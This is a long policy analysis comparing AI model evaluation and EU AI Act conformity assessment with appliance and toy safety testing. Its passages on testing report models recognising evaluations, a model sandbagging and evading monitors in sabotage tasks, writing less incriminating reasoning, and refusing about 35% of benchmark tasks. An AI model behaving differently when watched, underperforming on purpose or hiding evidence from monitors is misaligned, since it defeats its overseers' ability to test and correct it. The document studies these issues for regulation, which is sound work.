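If a developer releases a model with dangerous capabilities, the next thing to test is whether users can use them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes several such tests. In one, other AI models wrote prompts on biology, violence and cybersecurity, designed to make earlier OpenAI models give harmful help. Half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training, to check that Astra hadn't only learned to resist familiar attacks. In another test, the attackers conversed with Astra, adapted to its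 replies and tried repeatedly. Astra passed only if it resisted every attempt within the attacker's budget.

The second design resembles how laboratories rate safes. A TL-15 rating from UL means that a safe withstood 15 minutes of expert attack with common tools, and people understand that a burglar might still open it.

OpenAI also tested for prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or document to redirect a model that reads it. Astra resisted 99.79% of the time, up from 96.23% for its predecessor. If every attempt had the same independent 0.21% chance of success, an attacker would have an even chance of getting through within about 330 attempts, which a program can make in minutes.

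These scores depend on whether the tester runs the model alone or with the safeguards a product adds. OpenAI ran the jailbreak tests without the filters that surround the model in its products, so the tests measure only one layer of protection. Anthropic found in 2026 that Claude Opus 5 handled harmful requests better on claude.ai, where it receives safety instructions, than through the bare developer interface. A company that builds on that interface can't assume its product will do as well as claude.ai.

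Safeguards also distort capability scores. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that the model refused about 35% of the tasks in one independent test and handed work over to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, partway through. The testing company Vals AI published two sets of scores, one including the older model's answers and the other counting every refusal as a failure. For some of Astra's capability tests, OpenAI instead counted refusals as successes to get a cautious upper estimate. The commentary *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* argues that the few large jumps in those results are probably artefacts of this adjustment. All three methods are defensible, but a buyer comparing models would need to know which one produced each score.

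### What a clean record supports

Suppose a tester runs n independent trials and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of a clean run is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean run would still happen one time in 20:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound on p is about 3/n. For a service with 10 million conversations a day, the bound works out as follows.

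| Trials without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Daily failures still possible |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% (one in a million) | 10 |

Three thousand trials without a failure may be plenty when testing for clumsy answers, but they are clearly too few when testing whether a model will encourage someone to end their life.

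The trials also have to be independent. If a tester writes 30 scenarios and rewords each one 100 times, the 3,000 results may provide little more evidence than 30 independent trials, and 30 trials without a failure only support an upper bound of about 10% on the failure rate.

The formula also assumes that the test prompts are a random sample of real use. Even a random sample can easily miss rare situations. If one conversation in 10,000 involves a particular mix of medicines that the model always gets wrong, a random sample of 3,000 conversations has a 74% chance of containing no such case. The live service would make the mistake 1,000 times a day. Testers who write their own prompts may never think of the combination. OpenAI takes prompts from real conversations but picks difficult ones, and it warns that the resulting error rates don't represent ordinary traffic. Its tests are therefore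 good for finding weaknesses and comparing models, but poor for estimating how often a failure will happen.

Finally, the formula assumes that nobody is looking for failures. A kettle's owner has no reason to look for ways to make it give a shock, but some chatbot users do search for wording that gets past its safeguards. Once one of them publishes that wording, everyone else can use it, so a failure that random testing would find once in a billion trials can happen thousands of times in an afternoon.

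### Models that recognise tests

Volkswagen admitted in 2015 that software in its diesel cars recognised the official emissions test and ran the pollution controls fully only during it. Engineers wrote that software deliberately, but a language model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, because test scenarios often look artificial.

Making the scenarios more realistic helps somewhat. In 2025, testers built a more lifelike setup for simulated tasks, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated its sessions less test-like than those from a standard tool 74% of the time. But the problem has persisted in newer models. The news site Forkast reports that Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, ran GPT-6 Astra at high reasoning effort and found signs in 41.1% of samples that the model was aware of being evaluated.

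A model can recognise a test without changing its behaviour. OpenAI therefore distinguishes between a model that only reasons about how someone will grade or monitor it and one that acts on this reasoning in a way that undermines the result. But OpenAI measures both from the model's written reasoning, and it found that Astra controls that text better than its predecessor and is less likely to write anything incriminating. A lower count in a future model could mean that it recognises fewer tests or that it mentions them less often.

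If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, three million clean results would put a tight bound on its behaviour in recognisable tests but almost no bound on its behaviour elsewhere. Replaying real work is one way around this problem. OpenAI ran Astra in a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, and the company's monitors raised about half as many flags for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour as they did for the previous model. This is better evidence than an invented scenario would provide, at least for coding at OpenAI.

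Six days after the release, OpenAI added a note to the system card that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings. Anthropic made a similar adjustment in 2026, when it raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". In its risk report that August, the company cited greater uncertainty after disclosures that models had misbehaved during cybersecurity evaluations.

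### An assessment catalogue on a real system

AI assessors do have general procedures to follow. One of the best developed is the AI Assessment Catalogue, a long questionnaire from the German research organisation Fraunhofer that covers fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection. In *Practical Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues*, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2025) used it to assess an art installation in which a webcam reads a viewer's face and a film changes according to whether the viewer seems angry, afraid, calm or surprised.

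The attempt ended without a certificate. The software was reliable enough for its purpose but poorly documented, and nobody had checked whether it worked equally well for different groups of people. Its developers had moved on, so nobody could fix it. The researchers also found that the catalogue was hard to apply to a model on its own, because an assessor has to define the system around the model and what people use it for. A general-purpose model can be part of many systems and have many uses.

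Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026), in *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, then rebuilt the software and assessed it again. Their copy classified about 54% of faces correctly, which seems tolerable when guessing would give 25%. But its average confidence was only 27%, and its entropy, a measure of how evenly a model spreads probability across the options, was 1.38, close to the maximum of 1.386 for four options. The model was assigning nearly equal probabilities to the four emotions, which the documentation alone hadn't revealed.

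After the researchers added better data and a larger network, accuracy rose to 68%, above the 60% minimum, and the system met the catalogue's criteria for reliability and fairness. They did not examine the other four areas. Accuracy for people over 70 was only 46%. The researchers accepted this because older people weren't the installation's main audience, but said it would need fixing for other uses. They stressed that they were assessing their own system and that the result didn't amount to compliance with the AI Act.

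The exercise improved the software, which counts in the catalogue's favour. But the system performed only one task, with four possible outputs, and still needed two studies to reach a partial pass.

### Which AI tests resemble an appliance test

The closest match to an appliance test is a test of the ordinary software around a model. Suppose a shopping assistant can place orders, and a separate payment program blocks any order above €50. A tester can send the program many oversized orders without involving the model and check that it blocks them all. The program will still block such orders however the model behaves, much as a thermal cut-out protects a kettle whose thermostat has failed.

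Tests of narrow systems, such as the emotion classifier, are more like the clinical study of the heart alarm. They can produce a meaningful error rate if the test data represent the people who will use the system. Scripted tests for a specific forbidden output are repeatable, like the toy cylinder test, but they provide little evidence about unscripted attacks. Capability tests are better at showing that a hazard exists than at ruling one out. Tests of whether a model will behave well when it detects no monitoring are the least like the kettle's tests, because testing can itself change how the model behaves.

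All of these results also go out of date faster than a kettle's test results. The two versions of Mythos Preview had the same name but different scores. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) warns that an audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks. It proposes that auditors state the conditions under which each finding holds and let the finding lapse when those conditions change.

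Developers have started to run something like the abnormal operation test on their monitoring. OpenAI instructed Astra to evade its monitors, much as a tester short-circuits an appliance's thermostat to see whether the cut-out works. Astra could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes evaded the internal monitors while doing sabotage tasks. Appliance testers can usually simulate one fault at a time because two unrelated faults in a kettle seldom occur together. A model that sabotages its work and hides the evidence would be harder to guard against, because both faults would have the same cause.

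## Harmonised standards and the codes that stand in for them

The leakage limit of 0.75 mA for an earthed kettle comes from a standard, not from EU law. High-risk AI systems are supposed to get their own standards, but by mid-October 2026 only one had legal effect. General-purpose models have none. Their providers can use the Code of Practice instead, although it gives them less legal protection than a standard would.

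### From a request to the Official Journal

A harmonised standard begins with a request from the Commission to one or more of the three European standards organisations: CEN, CENELEC (for electrical products) and ETSI (for telecommunications). The request lists the legal requirements that need a standard and sets a deadline. The Commission sent its first request for AI in 2023, before legislators had adopted the AI Act, and a revised one in 2025. The work went to Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21), which CEN and CENELEC had set up in June 2021.

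National standards bodies, such as DIN in Germany, send experts to write the drafts. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) describes their drafting conventions. "Shall" marks a requirement, "should" marks a recommendation, and a section called Annex Z matches the standard's requirements to specific provisions of the law. Anyone can comment on the draft during a public enquiry, and the national bodies then vote on the final text.

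The European Commission then checks whether the standard meets the law's requirements. It described its checklist in February 2026, in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. The standard's wording should leave no room for arbitrary choices, and its tests should be reproducible. Its requirements should concern the product's design and properties, not the company's competence or resources. If the standard passes, the Commission cites it in the Official Journal.

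The presumption of conformity starts with that citation. A company that follows the same standard a month before the citation may have an equally safe product, but it has to prove this another way. A member state or the European Parliament can still object afterwards, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the citation.

If the standards organisations refuse a request, miss the deadline or deliver inadequate standards, Article 41 of the AI Act lets the Commission write common specifications. Following these gives a company the same presumption of conformity. A company that doesn't follow them must justify that its own solution is at least equivalent. *AI and Product Safety Standards Under the EU AI Act* (Pouget and Zuhdi, 2024) gives the example of the Commission's specification for medical tests that detect HIV or the virus that causes COVID-19, which sets the number of experiments,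 who should carry out the test, what to measure and the scores needed to pass. In February 2026 the Commission had no plans to write common specifications for AI, but said it would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate.

### Two court rulings on standards

The EU's Court of Justice clarified the legal status of these privately written documents in *James Elliott* (2016). The case began when the floors and ceilings of a Dublin youth centre cracked, and the builder, James Elliott Construction, blamed the crushed stone that Irish Asphalt had supplied. Ireland's Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice to interpret the harmonised standard for the stone. The Court of Justice held that it could, because a harmonised standard forms part of EU law once the Commission has cited it. The court relied partly on the Commission's control over the process, including its duty to monitor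 the work in detail and check the result. The Commission has since strengthened its oversight, and seven of its officials were following JTC 21 as observers in February 2026.

The second case concerned access to standards. Standards bodies normally sell their standards, so a company may have to pay to read a text that forms part of EU law. Two non-profits, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for four standards, most of them on toy safety, and the Commission refused. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), the Court of Justice ruled that an overriding public interest required disclosure, because people must be able to find out what the law is. The court did not decide whether standards bodies can hold copyright in such texts.

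That ruling covers finished standards. European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho noted in a letter to the Commission's president, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), that the court took no position on minutes, agendas or lists of participants. The Commission argues that these are not part of EU law and that publishing preparatory work would harm the standards bodies' commercial interests.

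### The AI standards so far

The first AI Act standard to complete the process was EN 18286, on quality management systems. CEN and CENELEC approved it in June 2026 and the Commission cited it on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). The standard covers how a provider organises its work, such as who is responsible for testing and how it handles changes. A company that follows the standard still has to show by other means that its system is accurate enough.

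Many companies had hoped to use ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for AI management. The Commission rejected it for this purpose because its concept of risk is fundamentally different from the Act's and its objectives also differ.

The other main standards were still drafts on 10 July 2026, when Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026) listed their status.

| Draft | Subject | Status in July 2026 |
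|---|---|---|
| prEN 18288 | Taxonomy | Public enquiry until 16 July |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Public enquiry until 30 July |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Public enquiry until 30 July |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | Public enquiry until 20 August |
| prEN 18281 | Computer vision | Enquiry over, comments under review |
| prEN 18283 | Bias | With the Commission, enquiry expected in September |
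| prEN 18284 | Data quality and governance | With the Commission, enquiry expected in September |

The first request had set a deadline of April 2025. When Commission officials reviewed all the drafts in February 2025, they found problems with the level of detail, the scope and the way the standards fitted together. If the high-risk duties had started on time, each company would have had to work out its own way to prove compliance. The European Union says in the recitals of the 2026 amendments that late standards, and delays in setting up national authorities and assessment procedures, made the burden heavier than expected.

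According to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), the Commission first proposed to start the high-risk duties only once standards and other support were available. Legislators chose fixed dates instead, so the first of these duties will apply in December 2027 even if the standards are late again.

The remaining standards could well be late for many companies. EN 18286 went out for public enquiry at the end of October 2025 and took almost a year to reach the Official Journal. At the same pace, a draft on bias that entered enquiry in September 2026 would get there around September 2027, less than three months before the first duties apply. *Making digital regulation work*, which draws on interviews with 23 AI providers in the EU, estimates that implementing a single standard takes six to twelve months. Companies can start from the drafts,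 but they may have to redo some of the work.

The amendments also require the Commission to request standards that cover the AI Act and other product laws together. The maker of a symptom checker, for example, might then be able to follow one set of procedures for both the Act and the Medical Device Regulation.

### The Code of Practice for models

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the standards under development are for the requirements on high-risk systems, so none of this work is aimed at general-purpose models. The Act also allows harmonised standards for these models, but legislators knew the standards would take years and provided for codes of practice in the meantime.

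The AI Office organised the drafting of the Code. Independent experts, including the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, led the working groups and wrote the text. About a thousand participants from companies, universities, civil society and governments could comment on successive drafts. The process began in September 2024 and ended with publication on 10 July 2025. Unlike in JTC 21, no national bodies voted on the text.

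The first list of signatories, from August 2025, had about 25 companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. No major Chinese developer was on the list.

The chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all providers of general-purpose models, while the safety chapter, which has ten commitments, applies only to those whose models have systemic risk. These providers must first write a framework for assessing and controlling systemic risks. For each model, they must identify the risks, run evaluations, estimate how likely and how severe the harm could be, and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. They must also add safeguards and protect the model's weights from theft. They report all this to the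 AI Office in a Model Report, normally by the time they release the model. The Code also sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents and allows simpler procedures for models similar to ones already assessed.

The provider sets its own criteria for acceptable risk. It has to define levels of risk, usually by what the model can do, and explain why a given level is acceptable. This resembles the approach in ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices, except that no notified body reviews the result before release.

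Commitment 8 requires the provider to assign four responsibilities within its organisation: overseeing risk, owning it (managing the risks day to day), supporting and monitoring that work, and providing assurance that it is effective. The people responsible need enough staff, money, information and computing power. The wording is open enough that the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) is devoted to interpreting this one commitment. It appeared in October, 15 months after the Code, and includes a detailed checklist for assigning the four responsibilities.

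### What following the Code gives a provider

The Act does not support the claim, common among commentators, that following the Code gives a presumption of conformity. Under Article 53(4), providers may "rely on" a code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is published. The next sentence gives the presumption of conformity to providers that follow a harmonised standard, and does not mention codes. Article 55(2) repeats both rules for models with systemic risk. The 2026 amendments left these paragraphs unchanged.

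A provider that follows the Code therefore has a recognised way to argue that it complies, but the Commission does not have to presume that it does. The Code itself states that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. By contrast, a kettle maker that has followed the cited standards is presumed to comply.

The amendments did change Article 56(6). Previously, the AI Office and the AI Board, which represents the member states, assessed whether a code was adequate, and the Commission could approve a code through an implementing act, giving it "general validity" throughout the EU. Now the Commission makes the assessment, and it must take the Board's opinion into account and publish its conclusion. The new version of the paragraph also removes the power to approve a code.

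Articles 53(4) and 55(2) still require providers that do not adhere to an "approved" code to demonstrate adequate alternative means of compliance. The Commission and the Board found the Code adequate in August 2025, and the sensible reading is probably that a positive assessment now counts as approval. On a stricter reading, no code can be approved any more, and even signatories might have to justify their methods as alternatives, which legislators are unlikely to have intended.

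Even without a presumption of conformity, signing has practical advantages, which could be substantial for a large developer. The Commission has said that it will focus its supervision of signatories on whether they keep to the Code. It expects other providers to explain how their own measures meet the Act, and they may get more requests for information. The Commission must also take commitments under a code into account when it sets fines, which can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

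### Who writes the standards

Critics of the system object more to private experts making decisions about discrimination or privacy than to private experts deciding how to test a plug. In July 2025 the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman that a few large companies dominated the AI standards work. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients, and release minutes and working documents.

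The Commission replied that the work needs technical knowledge from industry, and that companies are the main users of the standards. It cited a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of JTC 21's experts. The questionnaire is weak evidence against the complaint. The committee's online platform records which national body appointed an expert, but not who employs them, and an independent expert may be a consultant with corporate clients. A headcount also doesn't measure how much time each person can spend on drafting, and large companies can pay staff to attend meetings for years.

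Consumer groups, small businesses and trade unions do help write the standards. ANEC, which represents European consumers in standardisation, has experts in all of JTC 21's working groups, and CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* credits it with contributing to EN 18286 from the beginning. The EU gives ANEC an average of €1.37 million a year for all its standards work, from toys to AI. An association of small businesses leads the working group responsible for the standards on risk management and quality systems, and ETUC, the trade union confederation, leads a group on inclusiveness. But these organisations have no vote on the final text, and the Commission concedes that the cost and length of the process still make it hard for them to take part.

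ANEC's work on appliances shows that persistence can change standards. ANEC spent years arguing that European standards should protect the vulnerable users whom the international kettle standard generally leaves out, and it helped that everyone could agree on what a burn was. The European versions now allow for use by children from the age of eight, with supervision or instruction.

AI standards involve judgements on which experts have no special authority. Suppose a hiring program recommends 30% of men and 24% of equally qualified women. An engineer can measure the gap, but someone has to decide how large a gap is acceptable. Pouget and Zuhdi found that standards writers were reluctant to set such limits because they felt they lacked the expertise and the authority. ANEC and the digital rights group EDRi agreed that these decisions belong in the democratic process.

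If the standard leaves out the limit, however, each provider will choose its own. Pouget and Zuhdi suggest that the Commission could set limits through common specifications, with advice from civil society. This seems better than leaving the choice to the committee or the provider, because the Commission is at least accountable to Parliament. But setting limits this way would be slow, and the acceptable gap may differ between hiring and access to medical care.

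The European Ombudsman, Anjinho, closed the case on 25 November 2026, finding no maladministration and accepting that the Commission reviews the substance of standards before approving them (*How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). Anjinho still suggested several ways for the Commission to encourage more openness. The complaint was probably strongest on openness, since outsiders can't check whether companies dominate a committee without knowing who its members work for.

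A planned revision of the Standardisation Regulation, the 2012 law governing the process, could turn such suggestions into duties. KAN, a German body that works on standards for occupational safety, reports in *Another Roadmap for the Revision of the Standardization Regulation Takes Shape* (2026) that the Commission intended to propose the revision by the end of September 2026 as part of the wider European Product Act. CEN and CENELEC want the revision to preserve their partnership with the Commission and keep harmonised standards as the preferred tool. A rule that experts must disclose their employers and clients would be compatible with both aims.

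### Which parts of a model could have a standard now

A standard for documentation would be the easiest to write. The Code already includes a form for describing a model, and a standard could add a fixed format for test results. Bisconti and Galisai propose that providers list which functions they have and haven't tested, and report how much results vary between runs. The format could also require providers to state whether they counted refusals as failures, which would make scores from different companies easier to compare.

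A standard for process is also feasible, as EN 18286 shows for AI systems. It could specify who signs off a release, when the provider must repeat an evaluation and how staff can raise concerns. But under the Commission's checklist, a standard should set requirements for products rather than companies. EN 18286 could pass because Article 17 of the Act expressly requires a quality management system for high-risk AI. The Act has no such article for general-purpose models, so the drafters would have to tie each procedure to an existing duty, such as the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks.

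Security is partly ready for a standard. A model's weights are computer files, and companies have long experience protecting files with access controls, encryption and hired attackers who look for weaknesses. A standard could require specific protections against criminals and dishonest employees, but it could offer little assurance against a foreign intelligence service, because no affordable test reproduces what such an attacker can do.

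Behaviour is the hardest part. The Act requires providers of the most capable models to evaluate them with "standardised protocols", but a test that two laboratories can repeat with the same result is difficult to design. Suppose a standard let a model give harmful answers to at most 2% of 1,000 test prompts, and the model's true rate was exactly 2%. The standard error of the measured rate would be

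√(0.02 × 0.98 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0044

or 0.44 percentage points. One laboratory might measure 1.7% and pass the model, while another measured 2.4% and failed it. Two competent laboratories would disagree about half the time. A stricter rule, such as at most 12 harmful answers in 1,000, would reduce the chance of passing such a model to about 4%. The drafters can solve this statistical problem, provided that they choose prompts representative enough for the rate to mean something.

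They would still need to justify the 2%. Bisconti and Galisai recommend that general AI standards define test methods and leave the limits to standards for sectors such as medicine or rail transport. That works for a symptom checker, but a general-purpose model has no sector, so its standard would need limits for specific harms, such as giving workable instructions for making a nerve agent. Experts could write the test, but the Commission or legislators should set the acceptable failure rate.

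Even then, a fixed set of questions would be out of date before the standard was finished. More than three years passed between the Commission's first request for AI standards and the first citation, and developers released several generations of models in that time. Developers could also train their models on questions published in a standard, deliberately or by accident. A behavioural standard would therefore have to specify how to write, sample and score the questions, and leave the questions themselves to testers who keep them secret and replace them regularly.

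## Self-declaration or outside assessment: how the route to market is chosen

Standards affect who has to check a product as well as what they check for. A toy maker that follows every relevant harmonised standard can certify its own toy, but if the standards don't cover one of the toy's hazards, an independent assessor, called a notified body, has to examine the design. The AI Act has a similar rule for systems that recognise faces or emotions. It has no such rule for general-purpose models, so providers can release them without an outside assessment even though no standard for them exists.

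### The modules

The NLF includes a menu of assessment procedures, called modules, from which legislators choose when they write a product law.

| Module | Design | Production |
|---|---|---|
| A | The maker checks and documents it | The maker controls it |
| B | A notified body examines it, usually with a specimen, and issues a certificate | Needs C, D, E or F as well |
| C | Module B certificate | The maker ensures that each item matches the certified type |
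| D | Module B certificate | A notified body approves and audits the quality system for production and final testing |
| E | Module B certificate | A notified body approves and audits the quality system for final testing only |
| F | Module B certificate | A notified body checks every item or a statistical sample |
| G | A notified body examines the design of a single item | The same body tests the finished item |
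| H | A notified body approves and audits the quality system for design | The same approval covers production and testing |

Module G suits one-off products, such as a pressure vessel for a particular chemical plant. Module H suits companies that often bring out new designs, because the notified body approves the way the company works instead of examining each design. Variant H1 adds the design examination. Some other modules also have variants, such as those that add outside tests to the maker's own check.

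The NLF directs legislators to match the module to the type and degree of risk and to avoid modules that are too burdensome for that risk. If they make outside assessment compulsory, they should consider letting manufacturers choose between having the product certified and having their quality system certified.

### Four routes compared

| Product | Route | What an outside body does before sale |
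|---|---|---|
| Household appliance, EU | Module A | Nothing |
| Toy, EU | Module A if the maker has fully applied harmonised standards covering all the relevant requirements; otherwise B and C | Under B, examines the design and a specimen |
| Medical device, EU | The maker's own check for most of class I; a notified body for classes IIa, IIb and III | Audits the quality system; reviews the files of sample devices in IIa and most of IIb, and of every device in III |
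| Children's product, US | Tests at a laboratory that the CPSC accepts, then the maker's or importer's own certificate | Tests samples against the rules that apply |

A manufacturer can certify a kettle without outside assessment, even though a kettle can kill, because engineers have understood electric shock for over a century and the standards cover it thoroughly. The choice between self-declaration and outside assessment therefore depends on how well people understand a hazard as well as on how severe it is.

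The American route requires testing by an outside laboratory but otherwise relies on the maker's own declaration. The laboratory reports its results and doesn't approve the toy. The maker or importer issues the certificate and must normally have the toy retested at least once a year and after any material change. A toy sold in the United States therefore always gets some outside testing, while one certified under Europe's Module A may get none.

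The EU's new Toy Safety Regulation, Regulation (EU) 2025/2509, keeps the choice between the maker's own check and type examination (Module B). It entered into force on 1 January 2026 but applies only from 1 August 2030, and the 2009 directive governs toys until then. The biggest change to the paperwork is that a digital product passport, which customs officers can check electronically, replaces the declaration of conformity. This should make it easier to stop toys that have no documents, but officers can't tell from a passport whether a toy has a physical hazard, such as a bear's eye that comes off.

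### How often self-declared products break the rules

Nobody knows what share of self-declared products is dangerous. The spring 2025 campaign on toys and small electronics targeted suspicious goods, and 84% of the products that laboratories tested were dangerous. If laboratories had tested a fifth of the products and all the others were safe, about 17% of the total would have been dangerous.

In 2026, authorities checked nearly 1,700 listings for childcare and gym products on 35 online marketplaces. Only 58% of the listings gave the manufacturer's details, a responsible person in the EU and the product's identification, according to The Brussels Times' *EU spotlights progress in product safety rules, but 42% listings fall short* (2026). The authorities sent the marketplaces 560 orders about listings that broke the rules. Marketplace registration on the Safety Gate portal rose to 91%, from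 53% a year earlier.

The results don't show that 42% of the products were unsafe, because a cot's safety doesn't depend on whether its listing is complete. Missing details still matter, because authorities can't easily get a dangerous product recalled if they can't identify its maker. Many of the products also fall under the General Product Safety Regulation and carry no CE marking, so the results are little evidence about Module A.

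Testing a random sample of products would better show how well self-declaration works. If authorities bought 400 kettles at random and tested them all, they would know the failure rate to within about five percentage points. That is less than 1% of the roughly 46,000 products they check each year. Authorities tend to test suspicious goods instead. This is reasonable, because it removes a larger number of dangerous products from sale, but legislators can't learn from it how well self-declaration works overall.

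Even a high failure rate wouldn't prove that Module A was the cause, because a seller who puts a false CE marking on an untested toy would probably also ignore a duty to hire a notified body. Outside assessment does have one advantage here, because a marketplace can ask for the certificate and check it with the body that issued it.

Anonymous sellers are hardly a problem with the largest AI models, because so few models are above the Act's threshold that one office could read every provider's documents. They are more of a problem with hiring programs and other narrow systems, which, like kettles, could number in the thousands and come from companies inspectors don't know.

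### Article 43: the routes for AI systems

Under Article 43 of the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system for hiring, education, credit or policing assesses the system itself, without an outside assessor. The provider confirms that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements, checks the technical documentation against the rules for high-risk systems, and verifies that its development process and monitoring plan match the documentation. This is close to Module A, the procedure a kettle maker uses, except that Module A doesn't require a formal quality management system.

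Kaminski and Selbst object to self-certification for systems that affect people's rights, and find it in some ways even more surprising that it is also allowed for critical infrastructure, such as a system that helps run the electricity supply. Article 43(6) lets the Commission move any of these systems to outside assessment without new legislation, after considering how well the providers' own checks prevent harm and whether there are enough notified bodies.

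The rule is stricter for biometric systems, which include those that identify people at a distance, sort them by sensitive characteristics or recognise their emotions. The provider can choose the internal check only if it has applied harmonised standards or common specifications that cover the requirements. Otherwise a notified body must assess the quality management system and the technical documentation, much as in Module H1. The notified body can examine the training data, run its own tests and, if nothing else is enough, inspect the trained model.

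The first AI standard that the Commission cited covers only quality management, so if the high-risk duties applied today, the provider of an emotion recognition system would need a notified body to assess it. When the duties start to apply in December 2027, the provider will be able to self-declare instead if the Commission has cited the other standards by then.

AI in a regulated product follows the route for that product, and the Act's requirements become part of the same assessment. The notified body that examines a symptom checker's clinical evidence must therefore also examine its training data and its provisions for human oversight. The European Union's 2026 amendments made clear that the assessment also covers the provider's quality management system.

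The amendments also clarified that when product law lets makers check their own products, they don't have to hire a notified body just because a product contains high-risk AI. A toy maker can still certify a toy without one, but only if it has applied standards or common specifications for all the Act's technical requirements, as well as the toy standards. A talking bear whose AI is a safety component might therefore need type examination because the AI standards are late, even if it meets every toy standard.

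This provision also affects whether the high-risk rules can cover such a toy at all, since they apply only to products that require outside assessment. It is probably better read as keeping the toy within the rules and leaving its maker a choice of procedure, because the condition about AI standards would have almost no purpose if following the toy standards were enough to escape the rules. Another amendment excludes products that need outside assessment only because of risks such as radio interference, so the bear's wireless connection wouldn't by itself bring it under the rules.

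### Machinery moves, medical devices stay for now

Annex I of the Act lists product laws in two sections. The high-risk requirements apply directly to products covered by Section A laws, such as toys, lifts and medical devices. Almost none of the Act applies directly to products covered by Section B laws, such as cars and aircraft, and the requirements are supposed to be introduced through each sector's own rules.

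The 2026 amendments moved machinery from Section A to Section B so that makers of industrial robots would not have to comply with two overlapping laws. The Commission must now add equivalent AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. The law firm Cooley advises machine makers to watch for these additions, which will contain the specific requirements.

Some machinery will still need outside assessment after the move. The Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027, requires a notified body to assess safety components that use machine learning and have self-evolving behaviour, so the move mainly changes which law the assessor works under.

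The Commission proposed the same move for medical devices in December 2025, in a separate bill to simplify device law. According to the Petrie-Flom Center, a health law centre at Harvard, AI devices would have stayed within the AI Act's scope but without its high-risk requirements, although the Commission could have added specific rules later. The European Parliament went further in March 2026, voting to move every law in Section A to Section B, according to IPN's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

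The Council, which represents the member states, wanted to keep both sets of requirements for medical devices, according to the industry association MedTech Europe. The Council largely succeeded. Its 7 May agreement with Parliament kept devices in Section A, the law firm Gleiss Lutz notes. However, the final amendments let the Commission limit individual AI Act requirements where product law already gives equal or better protection. The Commission must specify these cases by August 2027.

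But the December 2025 bill is still pending, and Taylor Wessing (2026), another law firm, expected the question to be settled mainly through it. Parliament's health committee adopted its position in early December 2026 and largely kept the Commission's proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. The full Parliament was due to vote later that month, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026). The Council also has to agree.

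The TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing organisations, warned after the committee's vote that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients. Its members earn money from such checks, but the concern about exemptions is reasonable. If devices moved to Section B, a notified body would still examine a symptom checker under device law. Whether it also had to check the training data for bias would depend much more on what the Commission added afterwards.

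### What general-purpose models face instead

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has crossed, or will cross, the 10^25 threshold. The Commission may therefore know about a model well before its release, but the Act does not require the provider to wait for a reply before releasing it.

If the provider has signed the safety chapter of the Code of Practice, it also sends the AI Office its risk framework and a Model Report. The report serves much the same purpose as a kettle's technical file, except that a kettle maker hands over the file only on request. But the provider chooses most of its own limits, while the kettle maker tests against limits set by others. The kettle maker also signs a declaration that the kettle meets the law, and the Act doesn't require a declaration of conformity for a model.

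The risk framework is more like the quality system in Module H, because it sets out how the company will handle every model it develops. Under Module H, a notified body examines the system before the maker can use it to certify anything, audits it regularly and can withdraw its approval. Nobody has to approve an AI provider's framework. The Code does call for independent outside evaluators in many cases, but they only test the model and report what they find. They can't refuse its release, so the provider makes that decision itself, as a maker does under Module A.

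By the logic of the toy rules, the lack of standards for general-purpose models would be a reason to require an outside assessment. Legislators did not copy type examination in 2024, and there is a good practical argument for that choice. A notified body that examines an unusual toy can still compare it with known hazards, but few organisations could have examined a frontier model at the time, and they would have had no agreed limits to apply. A rushed certificate might have reassured people without making the model safer. This argument gets weaker as government institutes and private testers gain experience.

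The amended Act gives the Commission one role before release. Under Article 75(1e), if a high-risk system that the AI Office supervises needs outside assessment, the Commission is responsible for that assessment and entrusts the work to notified bodies. This could cover a biometric system that a developer builds on its own model, but not the model itself.

### American proposals for approval before release

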